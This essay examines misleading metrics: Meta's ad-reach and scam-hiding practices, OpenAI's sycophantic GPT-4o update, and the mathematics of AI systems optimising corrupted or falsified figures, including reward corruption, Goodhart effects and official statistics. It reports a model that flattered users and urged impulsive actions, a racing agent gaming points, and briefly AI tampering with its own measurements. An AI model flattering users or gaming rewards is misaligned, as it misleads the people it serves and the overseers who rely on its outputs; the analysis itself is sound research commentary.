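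In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let the advertisers claim damages as a group, with one judge dissenting, but did not decide whether Meta had deceived them. The case had begun in 2018 and was due to go before a jury in October 2025. That August, Meta asked to move the claims to private arbitration. Courthouse News' *Meta stab at arbitration misses in long-running class action over ad reach* (2025) reports that the trial judge refused and accused Meta of stalling. Meta appealed, and in November 2026 the appeal judges appeared sceptical of its request, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Pans Meta's Last-Minute Arbitration Demand* (2026). By then roughly nine million advertisers had claims in the case.

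### What researchers and the public did not see

Facebook agreed in 2018 to share data with Social Science One, an academic body, so that outside researchers could study how links spread on the platform. It told researchers that the data covered everyone. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed that the totals did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed posts. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data covered only about half of its US users, those who had interacted with political pages enough to reveal their leanings.

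The missing half could seriously distort a study. If politically active users clicked on false stories four times a year and everyone else did so once, the dataset would give an average of four instead of the correct 2.5. Facebook apologised and called the omission a technical error. This is plausible because leaving out the less political users would tend to make Facebook's audience look more partisan, which the company had no reason to want.

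On 14 August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers see which public posts were attracting the most reactions, comments and shares. Facebook had bought it in 2016. Meta offered the Meta Content Library in its place, which includes the view counts that CrowdTangle lacked. But only academic and non-profit researchers can apply for access, so most newsrooms lost theirs. Facebook had long objected that the posts with the most interactions are not the ones most people see. The objection is sound, but Facebook had itself used interactions to rank posts.

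A company can also mislead by choosing which of two accurate figures to publish. Meta's enforcement reports give the "prevalence" of harmful content, meaning the share of all views that contain it. According to Social Media Today, 33 states filed a complaint contrasting Meta's published rate for hate speech, 10 or 11 in every 10,000 views, with an internal survey in which 19.3 per cent of Instagram users and 17.6 per cent of Facebook users reported having witnessed hate speech or discrimination. Tennessee argued in its own complaint that the low prevalence figures gave a "false narrative" of safety.

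The two hate-speech figures are compatible. If one view in 1,000 contains hate speech and a person sees 200 posts, the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Survey respondents may also have counted posts that Meta's rules allow, so the gap does not show that Meta falsified its prevalence rate. The states had a stronger argument about selective disclosure, because Meta publicised the measure that made the problem look rare and withheld the survey. At a trial in August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed, according to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. Meta denied the states' allegations and settled that month without admitting wrongdoing.

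### Searches that came back clean

Meta's Ad Library, introduced in 2018 as a transparency tool, is a public, searchable database of the advertisements on its platforms. In December 2025, Reuters drew on internal documents to report how Meta had managed what regulators found there. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication, reprinted the investigation.

Japanese regulators were angry about fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff realised that officials were judging the company by searching its Ad Library. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people searched to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days.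 A legislator from the governing party said in an interview that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule.

Meta then compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries and used the tactic in markets including the United States, India and Brazil. It changed the library so that searches showed only current advertisements by default. It also had its systems recheck every advertisement that appeared in a new search, so outsiders who searched for scams helped remove them from the sample.

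Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading because staff deleted the scams from the platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. Both numbers do fall, but the number regulators see can fall much further. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' search terms bring up 1,000 of them. If staff delete those 1,000, the platforms have 10 per cent fewer scams, but the regulators see a fall of 100 per cent.

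The documents are better evidence of intent than any in the other disputes. Staff described the work as managing "prevalence perception" and wanted problem content to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. But the deletions did remove real scams, and Stone has said more generally that the leaked documents give a selective view of how Meta handles fraud.

Regulators used keyword searches partly because they lacked a better measure. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publishes how common scams are. However, according to the Reuters series collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta projected internally in late 2024 that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate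 advertisements. He said Meta had since found the true share to be lower, but declined to give it.

Executives had set targets to reduce this share to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. Reclassifying the legitimate advertisements would lower the share even if Meta removed no scams. The reclassification might be correct, but an outsider who heard that Meta had reached 7.3 per cent could not tell how much of the improvement came from enforcement and how much from the new definition.

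Stone instead cited a fall of more than half in users' reports of scam advertisements. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams or because people stop reporting them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged users. Those reports concerned messages rather than advertisements, but people whose valid reports are ignored or rejected have little reason to report scams of either kind again.

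### ChatGPT's thumbs-up

The chat assistant ChatGPT has its own version of the like button, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users can give each answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added this feedback to the training of an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

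OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's answers during training. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small shift in weights can be enough. Let P be the primary signal, U the users' feedback and w the weight on that feedback, so that

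score = (1 − w)P + wU.

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on P, the primary signal, and 0.6 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. When w, the weight on U, is 0.2, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.68 to 0.66. Raising w to 0.3 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.69 to 0.67, even though the candid answer still scores higher on P. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights. It said that changes to the model's memory and to the freshness of its data may also have contributed.

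Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The standard evaluations looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, which OpenAI judged by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

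The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of signal. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on that feedback will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts thumbs-ups. The testers' impressions came from a different source, so they deserved more weight than their vagueness suggested. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over concerns like the testers', even when user trials look good.

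OpenAI says it erred in choosing and combining measures, then made a commercial judgement that users liked the result. Nothing in the episode suggests deception, and the company withdrew the model quickly. Users could see the flattery themselves within days, but a slower change, such as growing dependence on the assistant, would leave few signs in any single conversation. Outsiders would need the company's records to detect it.

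OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Neither account defines the term or provides a way for outsiders to check it. They would need to know the survey question, who received it, which version of the model each person had used, and what had happened to people who stopped using ChatGPT. If the survey left out people who had stopped, measured satisfaction could rise because the unhappiest users had gone. Return visits would be no better as a measure, since flattery made people more likely to come back in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots.

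### Privacy, gaming and trade secrets

Platforms have some good reasons to control their data. Records of what individuals read and click can expose them, as the Cambridge Analytica affair showed when a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states included about $459 million for claims over that affair, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States*. But privacy does not justify withholding the share of revenue that comes from scams or the rule that a view must last three seconds, because neither identifies any user. Facebook added random noise to the Social Science One data to protect the people in it. That noise largely cancels out in large totals, but the error from omitting half the country's users does not.

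The risk of gaming is a better argument for keeping ranking formulas secret, because publishers who know that a comment earns 30 points will write posts to attract comments. Political parties in Spain and Poland adapted anyway by watching which of their posts spread. Secrecy did more to keep outside researchers from finding out why political posts had changed. With the Ad Library, regulators were testing Meta, so it was their search terms that needed to stay secret.

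Competitors might also learn something useful from the weights in a ranking formula or a chatbot's reward signals. Whether "reach" means people or accounts is much harder to defend as a trade secret, because it describes what advertisers are buying. Confidential inspection could protect the real secrets. Publicis asked for outside verification of Facebook's figures in 2016, and EU law now requires audits of the largest platforms and gives approved researchers a way to access their data.

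The 2026 settlement gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information and bars the company from making misleading statements about its safety features. The auditor will assess the youth-safety measures Meta agreed to, so Meta's own figures remain the main source for advertisers who want to check a reach estimate and for regulators who want to know how common scams are.

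## What an optimising system does with a falsified figure

Some wildly false figures change no decision, while others that are nearly right reverse one. The difference depends largely on how the error varies between the available actions. Let V(a) be the outcome people care about if an AI system takes action a, and M(a) the value that the measurer would then publish. The bias b(a) is the gap between them:

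M(a) = V(a) + b(a).

A poor proxy and a false report both contribute to b(a). The system receives only M(a), so it cannot tell them apart.

### Biases that change the ranking

A system that tries to raise a figure picks the action with the highest M. For any two actions a and a′,

M(a) − M(a′) = [V(a) − V(a′)] + [b(a) − b(a′)].

If the bias is the same for every action, the last bracket is zero and the published figures rank the actions correctly, however large the bias. The ranking reverses when the bias favours the worse action by more than the true difference between the two. The same algebra limits the damage. If the system picks â when a* would have been best, then M(â) is at least as high as M(a*), and so

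V(a*) − V(â) ≤ b(â) − b(a*).

An agency that adds 20 points to every result, give or take half a point, can mislead the system by at most one point when it compares two policies, because the 20 points cancel out. Errors that average zero can do far more harm if they happen to favour bad policies.

Outdated basket weights create a bias that varies between actions. Suppose the finance ministry's AI system is choosing between two policies to lower inflation. Policy A holds down food prices but raises bus fares and electricity tariffs steeply, while policy B spreads the increases more evenly. The agency gives food a weight of 60 per cent and services 40 per cent, although households now spend 40 per cent of their money on food and 60 per cent on services.

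| Policy | Food inflation | Services inflation | Published rate (weights 0.6 and 0.4) | Rate with current spending (0.4 and 0.6) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 45% | 24.0% | 31.0% | −7.0 points |
| B | 22% | 30% | 25.2% | 26.8% | −1.6 points |

The system chooses A, although inflation would be 4.2 points lower under B. The old weights understate inflation under both policies, but they understate it by 5.4 points more under A, which reverses the ranking. The two policies tie when food has a weight of 5/9 (about 0.56). An official could therefore change the system's choice by moving the weight from 0.55 to 0.57, which would change each published rate by less than one point.

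If a system minimises only inflation, dividing every inflation rate by three, as INDEC may have done, does not change how it ranks policies. The ranking can change if the system minimises inflation plus twice the unemployment rate. A policy with inflation of 25 per cent and unemployment of 6 per cent then scores 37, and one with 19 and 8 per cent scores 35, so the system should choose the second. Once the agency divides inflation by three, the scores are 20.3 and 22.3, and the system chooses the first policy, which has higher inflation.

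### Rules that respond to the level

Even a constant bias misleads a system that reacts to how high a figure is. Central banks often consult formulas of the kind that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, which raise the interest rate as inflation (π) rises. A simplified version for a country with a 5 per cent inflation target is

interest rate = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 5).

If the agency reports inflation of 10 per cent, the rule sets the interest rate at 2 + 10 + 2.5 = 14.5 per cent. If true inflation is 25 per cent, the rate should be 2 + 25 + 10 = 37 per cent. At 14.5 per cent, borrowers would repay less in real terms than they had borrowed, so a rule designed to restrain inflation would encourage borrowing and probably raise inflation further. Each percentage point the agency takes off reported inflation lowers the interest rate by 1.5 points.

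Falsified figures can also mislead a system whose objective has a stopping point. If the agency always subtracts 15 percentage points, a system instructed to bring published inflation down to 3 per cent will stop when true inflation is 18 per cent, even if it has ranked every policy correctly.

### Learning from a corrupted reward

A system that learns by trial and error does not know in advance what figure each action will produce. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours whatever earned more. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model such a system when the reward may be wrong. Their model has

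- a set of states the system can be in, and actions that move it between them;
- a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state s;
- a corruption function Cₛ for each state, which turns the true reward into the observed one: observed reward = Cₛ(true reward).

The system receives only the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues judge it by its regret, the amount of true reward it loses compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge from the start. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which a trained system circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. For official statistics, a state could be the condition of the economy under some policy, and the corruption function would be whatever the agency does to the figures.

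Everitt and colleagues prove that if a system cannot rule out any true reward or any form of corruption, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Their proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function hides the change. The system observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it cannot learn from any amount of data which one it is in. Whatever it does for t periods, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so anything it gains in one it loses in the other.

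The theorem is less bleak than it sounds, because hardly anyone believes that a statistical agency might invert every figure. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are plentiful, and that the system can reach any state and stay there. They then examine two learners, one that maximises the observed reward and one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. With n states open to corruption, both can still suffer an average regret of 1 − 1/n per period, or 0.98 with 50 states. After exploring everything, each learner settles on the state that looks best, and in some world that fits all the data, that state is one of the few corrupt ones.

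The proof describes a worst case and does not show that such worlds are common. But worst cases matter when someone chooses which figure to falsify, because the falsified figure may well be the one that looks best. The second learner's failure also shows that telling an AI system to treat statistics only as evidence does not help if it has no other evidence.

### Assessing a state from elsewhere

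In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues let the system receive reports on one state while it is in another. Suppose two regional offices each rate conditions in both regions as good or bad, and at most one office is corrupt. If both rate the north bad and the south good, those ratings must be true, because otherwise both offices would be wrong. If each office rates only its own region, the same ratings could mean that both regions are good, that both are bad, or that both ratings are correct.

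In general, the system can learn every true reward if each state can be assessed from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number that could be corrupt. If at most two could be corrupt, five are enough, because at least three accurate reports will outnumber the false ones.

This works only if honest reports agree exactly, but honest price indexes differ because they sample different shops. The limit q also has to hold in practice, and a government that can put pressure on every office at once leaves no honest majority. Finally, whether a report is corrupt must depend on its source, not on the state being assessed. If five offices all use the same falsified tax records for one province, their agreement proves nothing about that province.

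The theorem guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but that time may be very long. For a system with ten states, five actions and an average of at most two steps between any two states, the upper bound in the proof is five million steps. At one inflation figure a month, that is more than 400,000 years. The bound is loose because it assumes that the system moves at random, but a government cannot let an AI system try every economic policy to see how the statistics change.

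Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less where cross-checking is impossible. Their quantilising agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, its average regret is at most about 0.06. They tested the agent on a small grid with one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each and one corrupt square that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The table gives average rewards per step after a million steps.

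| Goal squares | Standard learner, observed | Standard learner, true | Random choice above 0.8, observed | Random choice above 0.8, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The observed rewards are almost the same throughout, so someone monitoring only the published number would have no reason to prefer the random method. The random method's true reward varied widely from run to run, and it did well only when good squares outnumbered the corrupt one. It might help a ministry that had dozens of sensible policies and a false figure for one of them, but not if the statistics agency inflated the figures for every policy the minister liked. Voters might also object to setting taxes at random.

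The model also keeps the corruption function fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when it changes or when the system's own actions influence it (an AI system's tampering with its own measurements is a separate failure). But statistical agencies can change their behaviour, and may start to falsify a figure only after it becomes a target.

### When optimising harder does harm

An AI system can compare far more policies than a committee can, and a more thorough search may find larger errors as well as better policies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, using the same equation, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. They draw many candidates at random, keep only those that score highest on the measure, and examine how the goal changes as they keep a smaller share. They mostly assume that the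 discrepancy is independent of the goal, in which case the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur.

If the goal and the measure's error both follow normal distributions, the correlation between measure and goal among the remaining candidates weakens very slowly as selection tightens. When the typical error is a fifth the size of the typical variation in the goal, the measure stays useful until the optimiser keeps only about four candidates in a million. If the goal has a maximum and errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail, further selection eventually stops improving the goal. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from an excellent policy. Measure and goal then become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring candidates,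 and further selection does harm.

For errors with such thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective an optimiser should be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of ρ across all candidates, the optimiser should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of them. That means keeping at least about the top half when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few social statistics come close to that, and a system that picks one policy from a thousand is even more selective, keeping only the top 0.1 per cent.

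The independence assumption fits random errors better than political ones, since a government has most reason to falsify a figure when the truth is bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. In their normally distributed case, each additional point on a very high measure goes with an average gain in the outcome of

(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(b) + 2c),

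where var stands for variance and c is the covariance between outcome and bias, which is negative if the agency flatters bad results. With c = 0 this is the earlier formula for lucky errors, which gives 0.8 if var(V) = 4 and var(b) = 1. The gain rises to 1 when c = −1. Mild flattery of bad results narrows the gaps between policies but keeps good policies ahead of bad ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the outcome varies more than the bias, which keeps the ratio positive. Without that assumption the ratio can turn negative, which means that policies with better figures have worse outcomes on average. For example, if the outcome V has variance 1, the bias b has variance 4 and their covariance c is −1.5, each additional point on the measure goes with an outcome that is a quarter of a point worse. The ratio is negative when the agency inflates the figure by more than one point for every point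 by which the outcome worsens.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which very large errors occur mainly when the goal is low. Stricter selection for high scores then pushes the goal towards its minimum. In one version of their formula, the goal averages 1 across all candidates but only about 0.0001 among those that score above 100. The fall is steeper when the errors have a thinner tail, because a huge error then requires an even lower goal.

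Nobody has established which of these cases describes official statistics. Random errors in an index built from thousands of prices should be close to normally distributed, but an official who can overwrite the final total can make the error any size, within some limit set by what people will believe. In late 2012 Argentina's official CPI showed inflation of about 10 per cent, but the official GDP deflator, a broader measure of prices, showed about 20 per cent. Cavallo and colleagues explain that a deflator showing 10 per cent would have implied real growth of more than 15 per cent, which nobody would have believed.

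There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising a proxy more strongly first improved performance on the true standard and then reduced it. Developers often restrain such training by penalising the model for moving too far from its original version. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that this penalty can fail when errors have thick tails, because some policy always combines a very high measured reward with a small penalty and a low true reward.

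### Police records as training data

Police forces in the United States have used forecasting software trained partly on their own records. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford examined thirteen jurisdictions that had used or developed such software while under government investigation or court supervision for unlawful or biased policing. Their term "dirty data" includes records of arrests based on planted evidence and crime statistics that police had manipulated for political or public-relations reasons. The link between dirty data and forecasting software was clearest in Chicago, where data from a period of documented abuses went directly into the city's system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little information was public for them to assess the risk properly.

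The study shows that the software was exposed to bad records, but does not measure how much those records changed its predictions. An invented example shows how the error could grow. Two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and each of the city's ten patrols records ten crimes in its district. With six patrols in the north and four in the south, the records show 60 crimes and 40. If software moves one patrol a month to the district with more recorded crime, after four months the north has all ten patrols and 100 recorded crimes, and the south has neither patrols nor recorded crimes. The bias b(a) now depends on the system's own earlier choices, and each new month of data seems to confirm them. The effect should be weaker for burglary, which victims report, than for drug offences, which police mostly discover on patrol.

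Several forces have since stopped using such software. In 2019 Chicago dropped its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings. Los Angeles dropped its location forecasts in 2020, citing cost, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. Since February 2025 EU law has prohibited predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but it does not ban forecasts about places, where the patrol problem arises.

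### How Argentine households corrected the official rate

Argentine households soon discounted INDEC's false inflation rate, and their expectations followed unofficial estimates. In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether people were ignoring the official rate or adjusting it. They told some respondents to an online opinion poll that annual inflation was about 10, 20 or 30 per cent according to either an official or an unofficial source, choosing the rate and source at random. They then asked all 3,138 respondents what they thought inflation had been over the past year. The control group of 750, who received no message, answered 28.3 per cent on average.

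| Rate in the message | Average answer, official source | Average answer, unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

Respondents' answers rose with the official rate, so they clearly did not ignore it. But the same number led to higher answers when it came from the government, so they did not take it at face value either. An official 10 per cent had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20, and an official 20 nearly the same as an unofficial 30. The official rate had been about 10 points too low for years, and respondents reacted as if they were adding those points back.

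Cavallo and colleagues describe this process with a formula. Someone starts with a belief about inflation, π₀, and a belief about the bias, b₀, then sees an unofficial rate u and an official rate o. The new belief is a weighted average:

π₁ = (1 − ω₁ − ω₂)π₀ + ω₁u + ω₂(o − b₀).

Suppose a person's earlier belief π₀ is 22 per cent, the unofficial rate u is 24 per cent, the official rate o is 10 per cent and the estimated bias b₀ in the official rate is −10 percentage points. Subtracting the bias corrects the official rate to 20 per cent. With weights of 0.3 on the earlier belief, 0.4 on the unofficial rate and 0.3 on the corrected official rate, the new belief is 6.6 + 9.6 + 6 = 22.2 per cent. Without the correction it would be 19.2 per cent. The person also revises the estimate of the bias, using the gaps between the official rate and both the earlier belief and the unofficial rate.

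About 61 per cent of the respondents had completed college or similar education, compared with 16 per cent of the population, and only 24 per cent had voted for the president, compared with 54 per cent. Reweighting the sample to match the population gave similar results. Cavallo and colleagues also warn that, in similar surveys, only about half of the reaction to such messages reflected real learning. In a comment published with their paper, Stefan Nagel objected that the official figures of 20 and 30 per cent came from the GDP deflator and wage growth, not consumer price inflation, and that the experiment worked only if respondents did not realise this. His objection weakens the claim that the groups were exactly matched more than it weakens the finding that people discounted the government's numbers.

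Nagel also cites a case from Ecuador, where a software bug distorted the inflation figures for several months and substantially affected people's expectations. Ecuadorians had no particular reason to suspect an error, whereas Argentines had heard from INDEC's own staff that the figures were false.

### What a machine would need to do the same

An AI system would need a record of where each number came from. In the experiment, "10 per cent" meant different things depending on its source, and a training set that merges official and private series into one column loses track of the source. The system would also need an unofficial series for comparison, preferably one that starts before the manipulation. Argentina's official and unofficial indexes moved together until 2007, which made the later gap visible.

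The system would then have to work out what form the bias takes. An official rate of 10 per cent when true inflation is 20 could mean that the government subtracts 10 points or that it halves the rate. If the official rate then rises to 20, true inflation is 30 if the government subtracts and 40 if it halves. Cavallo and colleagues note that uncertainty about the form of the manipulation would leave people much less well informed, and that a rational person would ignore an official figure that was pure noise. A fixed correction also becomes wrong when the manipulation changes or stops. If an honest government rebuilt the agency, a system that kept adding 10 points would overstate inflation by that amount.

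Excessive suspicion is harmful too. From September 2008 to July 2009, unofficial inflation in Argentina fell by 13 percentage points, but households' expectations of inflation fell by only 7. In the experiment, answers differed about twice as much between messages of 20 and 30 per cent inflation as between messages of 10 and 20 per cent, even when the source was unofficial. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that years of manipulation may have made people doubt any low figure, though they have no experiment from before 2007 for comparison. A system trained to distrust good news could likewise keep harsh measures in place after inflation had really fallen.

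Correcting the average bias is enough for an interest-rate rule but not for choosing between policies. In the basket-weight example, the published rates were too low by 4.3 points on average. Adding 4.3 points to both gives 28.3 per cent for policy A and 29.5 per cent for policy B, so the system still chooses A, the worse policy. To choose B, it would need a larger correction for A than for B, because the old weights hide more of A's inflation.

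Argentine households could correct the national inflation rate by roughly the right amount, but they showed little sign of knowing which of their own purchases had become more expensive. In 2013, when the government controlled the prices of hundreds of products, Cavallo and colleagues questioned shoppers leaving four branches of a supermarket chain in Buenos Aires. Over the previous year, the controlled prices had risen by 1.9 per cent on average and the others by 21.7 per cent. Shoppers remembered about the same increase for both groups of products.

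A system that had estimated the bias correctly would still need an incentive to use the estimate. An Argentine family gained nothing by believing the official rate, but an AI system rewarded according to the published rate gains by lowering it, even if it has estimated true inflation correctly. Its developers would have to reward it for improving the corrected estimate instead. In the finance ministry's case, they would need permission from a government that may itself be falsifying the index.

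## Legal independence for statistical agencies

An AI system would have less to correct in official statistics if ministers could not tell the statistics agency what to publish. Many countries have tried to prevent this by law, but a law against one kind of pressure may still allow others. An agency head whom nobody can dismiss still depends on the minister who sets her budget, and she may need a minister's approval to publish her results even if she controls the methods.

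### Five parts of independence

A statistical agency's independence depends on who appoints and dismisses its head, who chooses its methods, who decides its budget, whether it fixes release dates in advance, and whether it can obtain the data it needs while keeping confidential records from other officials. Three standards cover these matters to different degrees. The UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, are ten short statements that are not legally binding. The European Statistics Code of Practice applies to the EU's statistical offices. A 2018 US statute led to the "Trust Regulation", which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in October 2024.

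| Part | UN principles | European code | US Trust Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | No specific rule | Appointment on professional criteria only; grounds for dismissal set in law, and none that would compromise professional independence | Technical criteria for hiring staff; no evident limit on dismissing the head |
| Methods | Agencies decide on professional grounds | Sole responsibility of the head | The agency decides; other officials with such powers must delegate them to its head unless a statute forbids it |
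| Release dates | Impartial availability, but no calendar | Dates announced in advance; delays explained | Calendar for the whole year ahead; changes only for special, unforeseen circumstances, with a detailed explanation |
| Budget | No guarantee | Resources adequate to the task | The agency explains its own needs in the budget process; no guaranteed sum |
| Data | Free choice between surveys and administrative records; individual data confidential | Legal access to administrative records; individual data confidential | Sole authority over who sees its confidential data |

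The American regulation is the most detailed on publication. A parent department (Labor, for the employment figures) may not require that its officials approve a release, and its staff may not comment publicly on the data before the release. The European code offers the strongest written protection against dismissal, but a Greek court convicted Andreas Georgiou for using the "sole responsibility" that the code gave him.

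The American rules took effect on 10 December 2024 and cover sixteen agencies and units. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) describes how the government is supposed to enforce them. Each parent department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reviews compliance at least once every three years, with the first reviews due on or after 10 December 2026. A council of statistical officials can request an earlier one, but the main events of 2025 and 2026 came before any scheduled review.

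### A commissioner dismissed over a jobs report

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the main US figures on employment, unemployment and consumer prices. Its commissioner needs Senate confirmation, serves a four-year term and is the only political appointee in an agency of about 2,000 people (Smith, *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*). In August 2025 the BLS reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimate of job growth in May and June by 258,000. Within hours, President Donald Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said she had "faked" the numbers (CBS News, *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*), but he gave no evidence.

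The four-year term did not protect her from dismissal. The July figure was already public, so firing her could not change it, but it showed her successors that they might lose their jobs over an unwelcome revision. In the notation used for the Greek statistician's choice, the dismissal raised C, the personal penalty for publishing a correction.

Replacing her took a year. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, chief economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Antoni had suggested in an interview that the BLS stop publishing the monthly jobs report. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected the idea. Some Republicans opposed the nomination, and the White House withdrew it in September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had worked at the BLS since 2015 and was on leave at the White House. The Senate HELP Committee, which handles labour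 matters, approved him by 12 votes to 11 on party lines. The full Senate confirmed him on 7 August by 51 to 47, in a single vote that covered dozens of nominees.

A president could therefore remove the commissioner at once but could not appoint whomever he liked. The Senate's resistance to Antoni probably did more to protect the agency than any written standard, though it depended on a few senators from the president's own party. In the meantime, a career deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the BLS. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the agency would announce it in advance, with the supporting research.

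Earlier in 2025 the administration had also disbanded committees of outside experts who advised the BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. The Commerce Department began with the Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee. Former officials and committee members told The Dispatch that they worried less about partisans skewing data than about a slow decline in quality as agencies lost money and expert advice. The Trust Regulation requires parent departments to let agencies set up advisory groups and choose their members, which is hard to reconcile with closing those groups. Committee members knew the methods well enough to notice an odd change, though they could not have blocked a false figure.

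### Whether anyone changed the figures

Kathy Utgoff and Erica Groshen, who led the BLS under a Republican and a Democratic president, told Straight Arrow's *Trump claimed economic data is ‘rigged.’* in May 2026 that they had seen no manipulation of the agency's data and that its figures remained reliable. Groshen belongs to a group of former staff and experienced users who monitor the data and keep in touch with people inside the agency. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, also thought nobody had manipulated the figures. Utgoff and Groshen are loyal to their old agency, but they have criticised the administration loudly and had good reason to report any tampering they found.

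Later BLS releases contained bad news that an agency falsifying its results to please the president would have been unlikely to publish. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, the BLS published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. In December, with Matsumoto in charge, it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and it removed 78,000 jobs from its September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). These releases are weaker evidence against a small adjustment, because the actual November loss could in principle have been larger than 6,000.

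William Beach, who led the BLS in Trump's first term, considers the safeguards "impenetrable" to a commissioner who wanted more favorable numbers. Career statisticians collect and process the data by preset methods, without the commissioner's involvement. Utgoff said the staff would revolt if anyone tampered with the data, and Groshen expected mass resignations. This protection depends on staff being able to refuse an order without losing their jobs. The administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees, mostly in policy work, which would make them easier to dismiss. Groshen fears that the change will include statisticians, who do not make policy but produce figures that affect it.

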